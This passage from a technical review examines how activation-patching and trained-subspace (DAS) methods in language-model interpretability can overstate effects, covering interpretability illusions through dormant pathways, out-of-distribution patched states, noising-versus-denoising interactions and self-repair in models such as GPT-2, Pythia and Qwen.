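One example is the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", whose corrupted version replaces "sweet" and "cherished" with "vile" and "hated". At the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole state had an effect of 0.09 times $T$, while patching the trained direction had an effect of 0.86 times $T$. In pairs where the corrupted review was negative, patching the direction made one later head attend much more strongly from the last word to the verb, but patching the whole state did not.

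At 4,300 sites, the trained direction had a significant effect but the whole state did not, even in its best context. Most of these effects were small (median $0.04T$), but one in ten exceeded $0.43T$. Freezing attention reduced their sum by 75%. A map of trained effects would mark all these sites as relevant, even though patching in the whole state from the corrupted prompt does not significantly move the output towards the corrupted answer.

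The choice of target also mattered inside the network. Training with a squared error that targeted $T$ produced effects a median of 0.09 times $T$ above the whole-state effect, because most sites contribute less than $T$. When the same loss targeted the site's own whole-state effect, the result was close to that effect. An excess can also occur without training. Tanyel and Ayvaz summed the effects over all sites, excluding the indirect-object task. Patching the difference-of-means direction gave 0.88 times the whole-state total, and patching the average gradient gave 0.93 times, but patching the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times.

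Ranking trained subspaces by the effect they were trained on is circular, and changing the training target does not fix this. Training a subspace to match the whole-state effect removes most of the excess over that effect, but the score is then close to a number that the researcher supplied.

### The CausalGym ranking

In Pythia-6.9b, the largest model Arora and colleagues tested, DAS scored 9.95, ahead of linear probes at 3.42, differences of means at 2.91 and the first principal component at 1.81. They suspected that DAS led largely because it had access to the model's outputs. To test this, they replaced the two answers with the unrelated words "dog" and "give", trained DAS to produce them, and subtracted the control score. This left DAS with 2.48, behind probes at 3.79 and differences of means at 2.85.

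The control shows that DAS can impose an arbitrary answer, but it covers a whole task, so it cannot show which sites have inflated scores. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead divided each published score by the score of the whole-state patch. The median ratio for DAS was between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size, and DAS beat the whole state in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size. The other methods beat it in only 112 of 1,740 comparisons.

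They also found an error in the released code, which swapped the token positions of the clean and corrupted prompts. The error mattered only when the positions differed, and it affected 19 of the 29 tasks. They corrected the code and reran those tasks on five models. The difference of means rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%, and probes rose to a similar level. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as much as the whole state. The published ranking therefore underrated the simpler methods, and DAS still led them only because it scored higher than the whole state.

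DAS might have that lead because it patches better positions. To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the maps for six models and measured the whole-state effect in its best context at the positions where DAS did best. DAS exceeded this reference by 1.02 to 1.08 times its lead over the whole-state patch in the ranking, so better positions explain none of that lead.

The maps were more reliable than the ranking. Arora and colleagues studied how Pythia-1b chooses "any" after a sentence that begins "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", and concluded that the negation moves from "No" to "that", then to "has" and then to "landed". The largest whole-state effects follow the same path. But DAS also had effects of 1.1 to 1.4 times $T$ at the first word in layers 6 to 8, where the whole state had at most 0.06. Freezing attention removed at least 97% of those DAS effects.

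### The sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues trained their direction on prompts like the movie review above. For the published test, their code patched it at every position of a layer. These positions form a complete cut, so patching the whole state there has an effect of exactly 100%. At the best layer, the DAS direction scored 109.8%, compared with 71.1% for logistic regression and 73.9% for a difference of means.

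The excess is small enough to be chance. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code from three random starting points and got an average of 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0 to 137.4%, which contains both the published value and 100%. The interval is wide because there are only 22 to 28 test prompts per model and because it accounts for choosing the best of 24 layers after seeing the results.

Scores in six other models ranged from 79.0% in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 198.8% in Pythia-410m, but no interval was entirely above 100%. The interval for Pythia-410m, 91.9 to 271.0%, included 100% only because of a correction for the small number of prompts. The published score is therefore poor evidence that the direction outperforms the whole state or that the effect is inflated. The code also trained the direction by patching only the adjective, whereas the test patched a different site.

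### Comparing two numbers

Hindupur and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give the larger of two numbers. One clean prompt contained 99 and 61, and its corrupted version contained 12 and 61. They patched values from the clean run into the corrupted run. A successful patch makes the model answer 12, because the model treats the first number as the larger one but still copies that number's digits from the corrupted prompt.

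They describe the full-state patch as a reference, not an upper bound, because smaller patches can exceed it. Their results, from 400 held-out pairs, include excesses with different causes:

| Patched site | Patch | First digit as intended | Whole number as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number, layer 13 | DAS direction | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| First number, layer 13 | Full state | 7.2% | 0.3% |
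| Second number, layer 13 | First principal component | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Second number, layer 13 | Full state | 98.0% | 11.5% |

Patching the full state at the second number usually produced the intended first digit but the wrong second digit. For example, when 33 replaced 70 in the corrupted prompt, the patched model answered 30, combining the first digit of 33 with the last digit of 70. The patch had carried over the clean number's last digit along with its size. Patching only the principal component mostly avoided this error, so it scored higher on whole numbers without any training on the output. This is the ordinary case, in which the rest of the state contains something that spoils the answer.

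That explanation does not work for the first number, where the full state rarely produced even the intended first digit. Cross-entropy training could have inflated the effect of the DAS direction there. Accuracy can't show whether it did, because the full state may have moved the logits a long way without changing the top answer. Hindupur and colleagues trained the direction twice, and the two results had a cosine similarity of 0.99. This doesn't rule out inflation, because the cross-entropy directions that Tanyel and Ayvaz trained at the readout also agreed closely between runs.

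Results from the next layer give better support for the proposed mechanism, and they do not depend on a subspace scoring higher than the full state. A head in layer 14 copies information about the first number to the position of the second. When the first number had changed, patching a two-dimensional subspace at that position just after the attention step produced the intended first digit in 81.0% of cases, compared with 82.5% for patching the full state after the layer.

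### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting three things alongside the effect of any trained direction:

1. Measure the whole-state effect at the same site, in its best context, with a confidence interval. At a complete cut, it is simply $T$.
2. Divide the trained effect by the whole-state effect. If the interval for this ratio is above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
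3. If the whole-state effect is not clearly above zero but the trained effect is, do not conclude that the model uses the site.

In every case, the check also repeats the patch with attention frozen. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per test pair, plus some runs on the training pairs to choose the context.

At the verb "cherished" in layer 10, the trained direction had an effect of 0.86 times $T$. The whole state had a small effect, 0.102 in its best context (interval 0.093 to 0.110). The ratio was 8.5 (interval 7.8 to 9.3), so step 2 applies and most of the trained effect is excess. With attention frozen, the trained effect fell by 89% to 0.09, so most of the excess came from changes in attention.

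The check can reverse a ranking of sites. At the adjective "sweet" in layer 8, the trained effect was only 0.53, which would rank the adjective below the verb, but the whole-state effect was 0.54, more than five times the verb's. The check does not change the order of subspaces at a single site, because their effects all have the same denominator, but it does show which ones score higher than the whole state.

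### Limits of the check

The check tests the size of an effect, not whether the direction is the right one. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found that patching one residual-stream direction lowered the logit difference on the indirect-object task by 140.7%, while patching the whole state lowered it by 123.6%. Their other tests suggested that the direction was largely faithful to the model's computation, even though its effect was larger than the whole state's. They also built a small linear network in which a misleading direction, one that works through a dormant pathway, has exactly the same effect as the whole state and so would pass the check.

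The theory behind the check is first-order, and it fails in some places. Gemma-2-9B limits the size of its final logits with a nonlinear function, and in 47 of its 71 tasks the best direction at the readout exceeded the predicted maximum. When Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the limit, this no longer happened in any task. Inside the network, changes in attention also often made the prediction fail. These failures do not affect the check, because it compares two measured effects.

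The total effect $T$ is the wrong reference at a partial cut because the whole-state patch can exceed $T$ there, as it did at two words of a review in Pythia-410m. A subspace could then exceed $T$ without exceeding the whole state. The best context adds only one other region, so it can miss an effect that needs three regions to change together, and the site may then appear unused.

Opposing signals within a site are harder to handle. Suppose one subspace raises the corrupted answer's score by 1 and another lowers it by 1. The whole-state patch then has no effect, so a reader following step 3 would avoid concluding that the model uses the site, even though it uses both subspaces. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the output receives only the net effect. That is a good reason not to credit the site as a whole, but it does not show that either subspace is unused. Prompts that change only one of the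 signals can separate them, as the number-only pairs did for grammatical agreement.

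## Effects that run through pathways the model does not normally use

Patching a subspace can be misleading even when its effect is no larger than that of patching the whole state, because the effect may reach the output through a part of the model that is inactive on ordinary prompts. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The subspace in question combines two directions that have no effect when patched separately.

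The first direction has different values in the two runs, but nothing downstream reads it. Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second, which they call dormant, can change the output but has the same value in both runs, so patching it alone changes nothing. Let $u$ be the disconnected direction and $r$ the dormant one, and patch the direction halfway between them, $v = (u + r)/\sqrt2$. Since $r^\top\Delta = 0$, the patch moves the state by

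$$vv^\top\Delta = \tfrac12\,(u^\top\Delta)\,(u + r)$$

The runs differ only along $u$, but the patch also moves the state along $r$, which later layers read. If the patched direction is at an angle $\alpha$ from $u$, the step along $r$ is proportional to $\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$. This is largest at 45 degrees, where the direction is an equal mixture of $u$ and $r$.

### A toy network

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number. It writes its input $x$ to a hidden state along (1, 0, 1) and reads the output along (0, 2, 1), so

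$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first coordinate is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output. Suppose the clean input is 5 and the corrupted input is 1, so the total effect $T$ is 4.

| Patched direction | Patched state | Output | Raw effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 4 |
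| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 5) | 1 | 4 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 5) | 9 | −4 |

Patching (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the full effect even though the third coordinate keeps its clean value. The output falls because the patch changes the second coordinate, which is 0 for every input, to −2.

The last three directions in the table form a partition, and their effects of 4, 4 and −4 add up to $T$. The misleading direction would tie for first in a ranking of that partition. Patching the first two coordinates together has no effect, because the patch then copies each coordinate's own value and the second stays at 0. The illusion therefore requires a subspace that contains a mixture of the two directions but does not contain both.

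### The indirect-object experiment

Makelov and colleagues chose to look for the illusion in the layer-8 MLP of GPT-2 small. This MLP lies between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. It also has many disconnected directions. A matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ maps its 3,072 hidden activations to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the MLP's output.

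Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in these activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. The paired prompts differed only in the order of the first two names. The test prompts used a template, names, objects and places that did not appear in training.

They then split each direction into a part that later computation reads and a part that it does not, and patched each part separately. For the MLP direction, the unread part is the component that $W_{\text{out}}$ maps to zero. For the residual-stream direction, the read part is its projection onto the 192 dimensions that the queries of the three Name Movers read. The table gives the fall in logit difference as a percentage of its clean value.

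| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Read part of MLP direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Unread part of MLP direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual-stream state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Read part of residual-stream direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Unread part of residual-stream direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |

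Removing the unread part of the MLP direction eliminates most of the direction's effect, although patching the unread part alone does nothing. Patching the whole MLP slightly improves the model's performance. By contrast, the residual-stream direction keeps about nine tenths of its effect when only its read part remains.

The MLP's output gives further evidence of a dormant pathway. In normal runs, its component along the direction that moves the Name Movers' attention depends only weakly on the order of the names. After the patch, this dependence is strong and has the opposite sign.

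Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights. They patched along this direction and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference more than patching the original MLP direction did. The effect therefore depends more on the MLP's place in the network than on what it has learned.

Larger subspaces can also produce effects through pathways the model does not normally use. Patching a 100-dimensional DAS subspace in the same MLP lowered the logit difference by 62%. Makelov and colleagues then split each of its 100 basis vectors into read and unread parts and patched the 200-dimensional subspace that these parts span. Although this subspace contains the original one, the effect was only 17%, because the patch now set the read and unread parts independently. The same procedure in the residual stream left the effect almost unchanged,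 at 200% compared with 190%.

### Factual recall and rank-one edits

The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 XL on factual recall. For each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, Makelov and colleagues trained an MLP direction to make the model give the other fact's answer. The patches often succeeded, but patching only the read part had no effect. Patching the whole MLP activation hardly changed the logit difference.

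These patches are closely related to ROME, the method that Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced for editing facts. ROME replaces $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}} + ab^\top$, a rank-one change that adds $(b^\top z)\,a$ to the MLP's output when its hidden activation is $z$. Patching a direction $v$ adds $(v^\top\Delta)\,W_{\text{out}}v$. The two changes are identical at the patched token if

$$a = (v^\top\Delta)\,W_{\text{out}}v, \qquad b^\top z_{\text{clean}} = 1$$

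Any such patch can therefore become a permanent edit, and a patch of this kind can approximate a permanent edit. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues closely matched ROME edits by intervening on one direction. When they removed the unread part of that direction, the intervention achieved less than a thousandth of the possible rise in the new answer's probability.

This helps explain why ROME also works in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* Researchers often check a localisation by editing the model at the chosen site and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues argue that this check is incomplete, because it does not show whether another site would have worked as well. An MLP can provide a dormant pathway for the edit whether or not it stores the fact. Using such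 a pathway is not a defect in an edit, which is meant to change the model, but a successful edit cannot confirm that a highly ranked site holds the original information.

### Illusion or distributed computation

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They obtained similar results on the indirect-object task, with accuracies of 70% for the residual-stream direction and 4% for the MLP direction, but argue that such effects are normal for distributed representations. Nothing prevents prompts from producing states with components along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can also have a large component that those layers do not read.

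Their main example is the direction (0, 0, 1) in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. Its read part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this short vector lowers the output by 0.8 instead of 4, so the split test appears to reject the faithful direction. By the same calculation, the misleading direction would keep 40% of its effect, twice the share that the faithful one keeps.

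However, Makelov and colleagues rescale the read part to unit length, as an ordinary subspace patch requires. This removes the discrepancy, because both directions have the same rescaled read part, (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching it has the full effect of 4. Wu and colleagues state instead that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. With rescaling, both the faithful direction and the misleading one pass the test, so it is still unreliable in this network.

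A change of coordinates makes the disagreement harder to settle. Makelov and colleagues rotate the toy network's hidden state so that its axes are (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3. The first new coordinate carries the input to the output. The second varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the third could affect the output but is always zero. The network still computes the same function, but the misleading direction is now the axis that carries the input to the output, as the faithful direction was before the rotation. They reply that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, which they treat as separate units because model components have different functions.

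The two sides also disagree about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues consider an accuracy of 4.2% a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the logit difference can halve while the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. This happens when the clean difference is tiny, but here it averages about 3.5. A fall of 46.7% is therefore about 1.6 logits, which cuts the odds on the right name by a factor of five. Their stronger objection is to the factual-recall experiment, where a direction trained on one pair of facts may not work on any other and tests only the trivial hypothesis that the model returns the other prompt's answer.

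Researchers still disagree about whether the layer 8 MLP takes no part in the task or contains two signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues favour the first view. Their argument implies that almost any MLP between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it will contain a direction that can steer the output, and it would be surprising if all these MLPs carried signals that cancelled exactly. The random-weight experiment also supports their view. The MLP direction could still appear in a ranking of directions that can steer the output, but it should be left out of a ranking of what the model relies on.

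### How far the residual stream protects a ranking

Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream because it is a bottleneck. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through the stream's state there, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP by staying in the stream. They also found no direction in the stream after layer 8 that leaves the queries of all later attention heads unchanged, so the stream there has no exactly disconnected directions like those inside an MLP.

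This protection is partial. The Name Movers' queries read 192 of the 768 dimensions, so activations can differ between the prompts along a direction in the other 576 with little influence on the heads that matter most for this task. A direction that mixes such variation with something those heads read can have an inflated effect, as DAS directions often do. The bottleneck also applies to one position at a time, so a signal can bypass a patched state through other positions.

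A more extreme problem arises when the search is not restricted to linear subspaces. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the rotation in DAS with an arbitrary invertible function. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm this way. In their experiments, interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect-object task reached 100% in language models with random weights. They also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task. Ranking subspaces avoids this problem because every patch uses a linear projection, but the toy network shows that a linear projection can still activate a dormant pathway.

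### States that no prompt produces

A dormant pathway becomes active only when a patch creates a state unlike those of ordinary prompts. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues show that patches easily create such states. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that for almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates, combining some pair of natural states in this way gives a state outside the shape. They also found abnormal states in language models after three common interventions: adding a difference of means, reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder, and patching with DAS.

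Many of these abnormal states are harmless. Later layers may ignore the unusual part, or may respond only to the sign of a value whose size has changed. But Grant and colleagues also give an example in which simply adding a difference of means opens a hidden pathway. One unit in their small network computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is silent for all four. Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit's output is now 0.5, and it alone changes the decision to class A.

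This undermines a claim about how the network normally recognises class A, but not a claim that the added vector can change the answer. Some effects also appear only when the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same altered state gives class A in one context and an unexpected third class in another.

Huang and Hahn give three reasons why their NDM subspaces should avoid the illusion: the method looks for nearly independent subspaces, they patch the residual stream, and they inspected what the subspaces contain. The first reason is the strongest. If two subspaces are fully independent, any content of one can occur with any content of the other, so a patch creates no unnatural combination. In the toy network, the components along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 are always equal, so they have high mutual information and NDM would merge them. Patching the merged subspace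 has no effect. But NDM only reduces dependence, and it measures it on ordinary text, whereas a set of task prompts may link variables that are otherwise unrelated.

For trained subspaces, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the DAS loss that keeps each patched state close to the average natural state with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty made the patched states more natural without reducing accuracy. They caution that the penalty lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

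### Splitting a direction and tracing its sources

To apply the split test to a highly ranked direction $d$ in the residual stream, one first chooses the readers. If the only reader is a single output, as in the toy network, every direction has the same read part. If the readers include every later head, no part of $d$ is unread, so the test removes nothing. A sensible choice is the heads that path patching has identified for the task. The Name Movers' queries read 192 dimensions, which contain about half the length of a random direction and 91% of the length of the DAS direction.

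The second test identifies which components write the signal. Because the residual stream is a sum, $d^\top\Delta$ splits exactly into contributions from the token embedding and from each earlier head and MLP. Makelov and colleagues compared how strongly each component wrote along the DAS direction for the two name orders. Among the heads, only the S-Inhibition heads differed, as the known circuit predicts. Patching the misleading MLP direction also pushes the residual stream along the DAS direction, but the MLP does not write this signal there in normal runs. Repeating the calculation for the read part of $d$ is useful because a component that writes only to the unread part cannot be the source of a signal that the chosen readers use.

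### Comparing patched states with natural ones

A patched state's component inside the subspace always looks natural because it comes from a real run. In the toy network, the abnormal value appears only in the second coordinate. Measuring how far the whole patched state lies from natural states also works poorly as a test.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether patches can work through pathways the model does not normally use. They added hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, and set the thresholds so high that the pathways stayed inactive on every unpatched prompt in their tests of grammatical agreement and gendered pronouns. They then patched the residual stream. If a successful patch stopped working when they switched off the added pathways, the patch had worked through the wrong mechanism.

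Liu and Chen scored each test by its AUC. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so patches that worked through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to a natural state than genuine ones. They suggest that a small change can alter the model's decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

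In a better test, Liu and Chen repeated each patched run while keeping every later MLP neuron they monitored within its range on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual ranges. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it misses pathways that act through attention.

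These experiments show that a search that patches the residual stream can still use hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task with the more visible kinds of pathway present, 81 to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2 small, penalising unnatural downstream activity reduced this share from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

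The same downstream test found little sign of hidden pathways in the unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful ordinary patches, including DAS patches, depended heavily on neurons outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen then made DAS search outside its original direction and the leading principal component. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes showed this dependence, which suggests that the genuine signal extends beyond a few directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on grammatical agreement showed it. The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against pathways that push individual neurons out of range, because in the models with added pathways, the test caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that did so but at most 2.6% of those that kept every neuron within its range.

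## How redundancy and interaction change the ranking

A patch that acts only through the model's normal pathways can still give a misleading effect size, because the effect of one subspace depends on what the rest of the model holds at the time. Take three one-dimensional subspaces with values $a$, $b$ and $c$, and suppose the output is

$$ab + 0.5c$$

All three values are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so the total effect $T$ is 1.5. Noising either $a$ or $b$ makes the product 0 and lowers the output by 1, while noising $c$ lowers it by only 0.5. Denoising reverses the order. Restoring $a$ alone has no effect on the output because $b$ is still 0, whereas restoring $c$ raises the output by 0.5.

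If the output is $\max(a, b) + 0.5c$ instead, $a$ and $b$ are redundant. Noising either one alone has no effect because the other keeps the maximum at 1, while denoising either one alone restores the maximum to 1.

| Subspace | Product, noising | Product, denoising | Maximum, noising | Maximum, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $c$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
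| Sum | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The denoising effects here are the patched output minus the corrupted output, so a positive value in any column means the clean value supports the right answer. None of the four sums equals 1.5. A researcher who used only noising on the redundant model would discard $a$ and $b$, even though they together account for two thirds of $T$.

### Four runs for one component

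Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, showed exactly how the two kinds of effect are related. Their formula needs four runs. Let $Y_{11}$ be the output of the clean run and $Y_{00}$ that of the corrupted run. The first subscript stands for the rest of the model and the second for the component under test, so $Y_{10}$ is the noised run and $Y_{01}$ the denoised run. Then

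$$\underbrace{Y_{11} - Y_{10}}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{Y_{01} - Y_{00}}_{\text{denoising}} + I, \qquad I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

The term $I$ is the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. Transformers always have such a bypass because the residual stream carries earlier information past every head and MLP. The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus $I$, which gives $1 = 0 + 1$ for $a$ in the product and $0 = 1 + (-1)$ for $a$ in the maximum.

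Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect because only the component's own change can reach the output while the bypass keeps its corrupted values. Denoising measures what the component does inside a corrupted run. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" would move the interaction into the other effect, so "pure" does not mean more accurate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a finding instead of trying to remove it.

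They also proved how large it can be. Let $\delta_s$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_r$ the change in the bypass, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream that the component writes to. If the output is a smooth function,

$$I = \delta_s^\top \bar H\, \delta_r, \qquad |I| \le \|\delta_s\|\,\|\delta_r\|\,\max\|H\|$$

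where $\bar H$ is the average of $H$ over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs, and the maximum is taken over the same region. In the product, both changes have length 1 and the second derivative with respect to $a$ and $b$ is 1, which gives the interaction of 1.

This explains why noising and denoising agree more closely when the two prompts are similar. Halving both changes cuts the bound on the interaction to a quarter, while the effects fall by roughly half, so the interaction becomes a smaller share of the measured effect. If the later computation is linear across the four runs, the interaction is zero however different the prompts are.

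### How far the two rankings disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head of GPT-2 small by its average noising effect and again by its average denoising effect. The rank correlation between the two lists depended strongly on the corruption:

| Task | Corruption | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
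| Indirect object | Names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Gendered word changed | 0.603 |
| Later year | Starting year changed to one ending in 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The last two tasks gave even lower correlations in larger models, down to 0.15 for indirect objects in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for years in GPT-2 XL.

The high correlation with swapped names may be due partly to averaging, as well as to the similarity of the prompts. If a dataset contains every swapped pair in both directions, noising and denoising have the same average effects, so the average interaction is zero even if the interaction is large on every prompt. Breaking the results down by prompt would reveal such interactions.

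Tests on artificial models can also overstate how well a ranking method works. Researchers often test patching methods on transformers compiled from short programs, where the right circuit is known in advance. The compiler, Tracr, gives each program variable its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction in 99 of 129 such programs, so good results on them are weak evidence that a ranking method can handle interaction.

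### The indirect-object heads under both rankings

The most detailed results come from 1,000 indirect-object prompts corrupted with three unrelated names. They concern whole attention heads, not subspaces. Ranks run from 1 to 144, with the most helpful head first:

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
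| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | 0.08 (12) | −0.02 (128) | −0.10 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) | 0.54 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

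Noising ranks the S-Inhibition heads and the heads that feed into them highest, and drops the leading Name Mover to twelfth place. Replacing head 9.6's output in the clean run raises the logit difference, so a signed ranking places that head even lower, among the most harmful in the model.

Denoising has the opposite weakness. It ranks the three Name Movers as the top three but gives almost no score to the heads that detect the repeated name, because restoring those heads' signal in a sentence about Alice, Bob and Carol does not help the model choose between "Mary" and "John".

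The large negative interaction of 9.9 probably comes from later heads that respond to its output. Negative Name Mover 10.7 attends to a name that the model is about to predict and lowers that name's score. In the clean run, removing 9.9's contribution also reduces this suppression, so the net loss is small. In the corrupted run, "Mary" is not in the prompt, so 10.7 cannot attend to it, and 9.9's restored output reaches the logits with almost no suppression.

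Interactions between groups can be larger than the effects of the groups themselves. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the 26 heads of the published circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they noised all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68, and the fall was smaller on 860 of the 1,000 prompts. The difference comes from the 118 heads outside the circuit. Noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already noised.

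### Chains, redundancy and conditional harm

Patching two components together shows how they depend on each other. The cross-interaction of $A$ and $B$ is the effect of noising both minus the sum of the effects of noising each alone. Noising both $a$ and $b$ has an effect of 1 in both the product and the maximum. Their separate effects sum to 2 in the product and 0 in the maximum, so the cross-interaction is −1 in the product and +1 in the maximum. These signs are opposite to those of $I$, because $I$ compares a component in a clean context with the same component in a corrupted one.

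A negative cross-interaction suggests a chain, because once one link is broken, breaking the next has less effect. The interaction was negative for all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head with one of the Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token heads that feed it, and the lowest value was −0.50.

A positive cross-interaction is harder to interpret because it can mean either that two heads are redundant or that one head's harm depends on the other. All eight pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a Negative Name Mover had a positive cross-interaction, even though these heads do different jobs. Noising S-Inhibition head 8.6 reduced the harm done by Negative Name Mover 10.7 from 1.25 to 0.62, which points to dependence rather than redundancy. The heads' separate effects can distinguish the two cases, since redundant heads push the output in the same direction.

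The backup heads show why one interaction score per head is not enough. Wang and colleagues labelled eight heads as backups after knocking out the Name Movers, and found that four of them behave much like Name Movers. In the later measurements, three of these four had almost the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were noised, with cross-interactions of at most 0.02. Head 11.2, which normally favours the wrong name, changed the most, with its effect going from −0.36 to +0.24.

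In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the total direct contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. This rise is close to the sum of the eight cross-interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured, about 1.06, more than half of which comes from head 11.2. The agreement is only suggestive because the two quantities are defined differently, but it does imply that the label "backup" fits the eight heads as a group better than it fits most of them individually.

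### Self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and so encourages spare capacity. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled this out as a general explanation by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time on factual prompts, later attention layers contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. For middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The effect of replacing a layer was therefore a poor guide to how much that layer contributed directly to the answer.

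In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the work to single heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If replacing a head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was common in later layers, and sometimes the model did better without the head. But the amount varied so much from token to token that they doubted a single mechanism could explain it.

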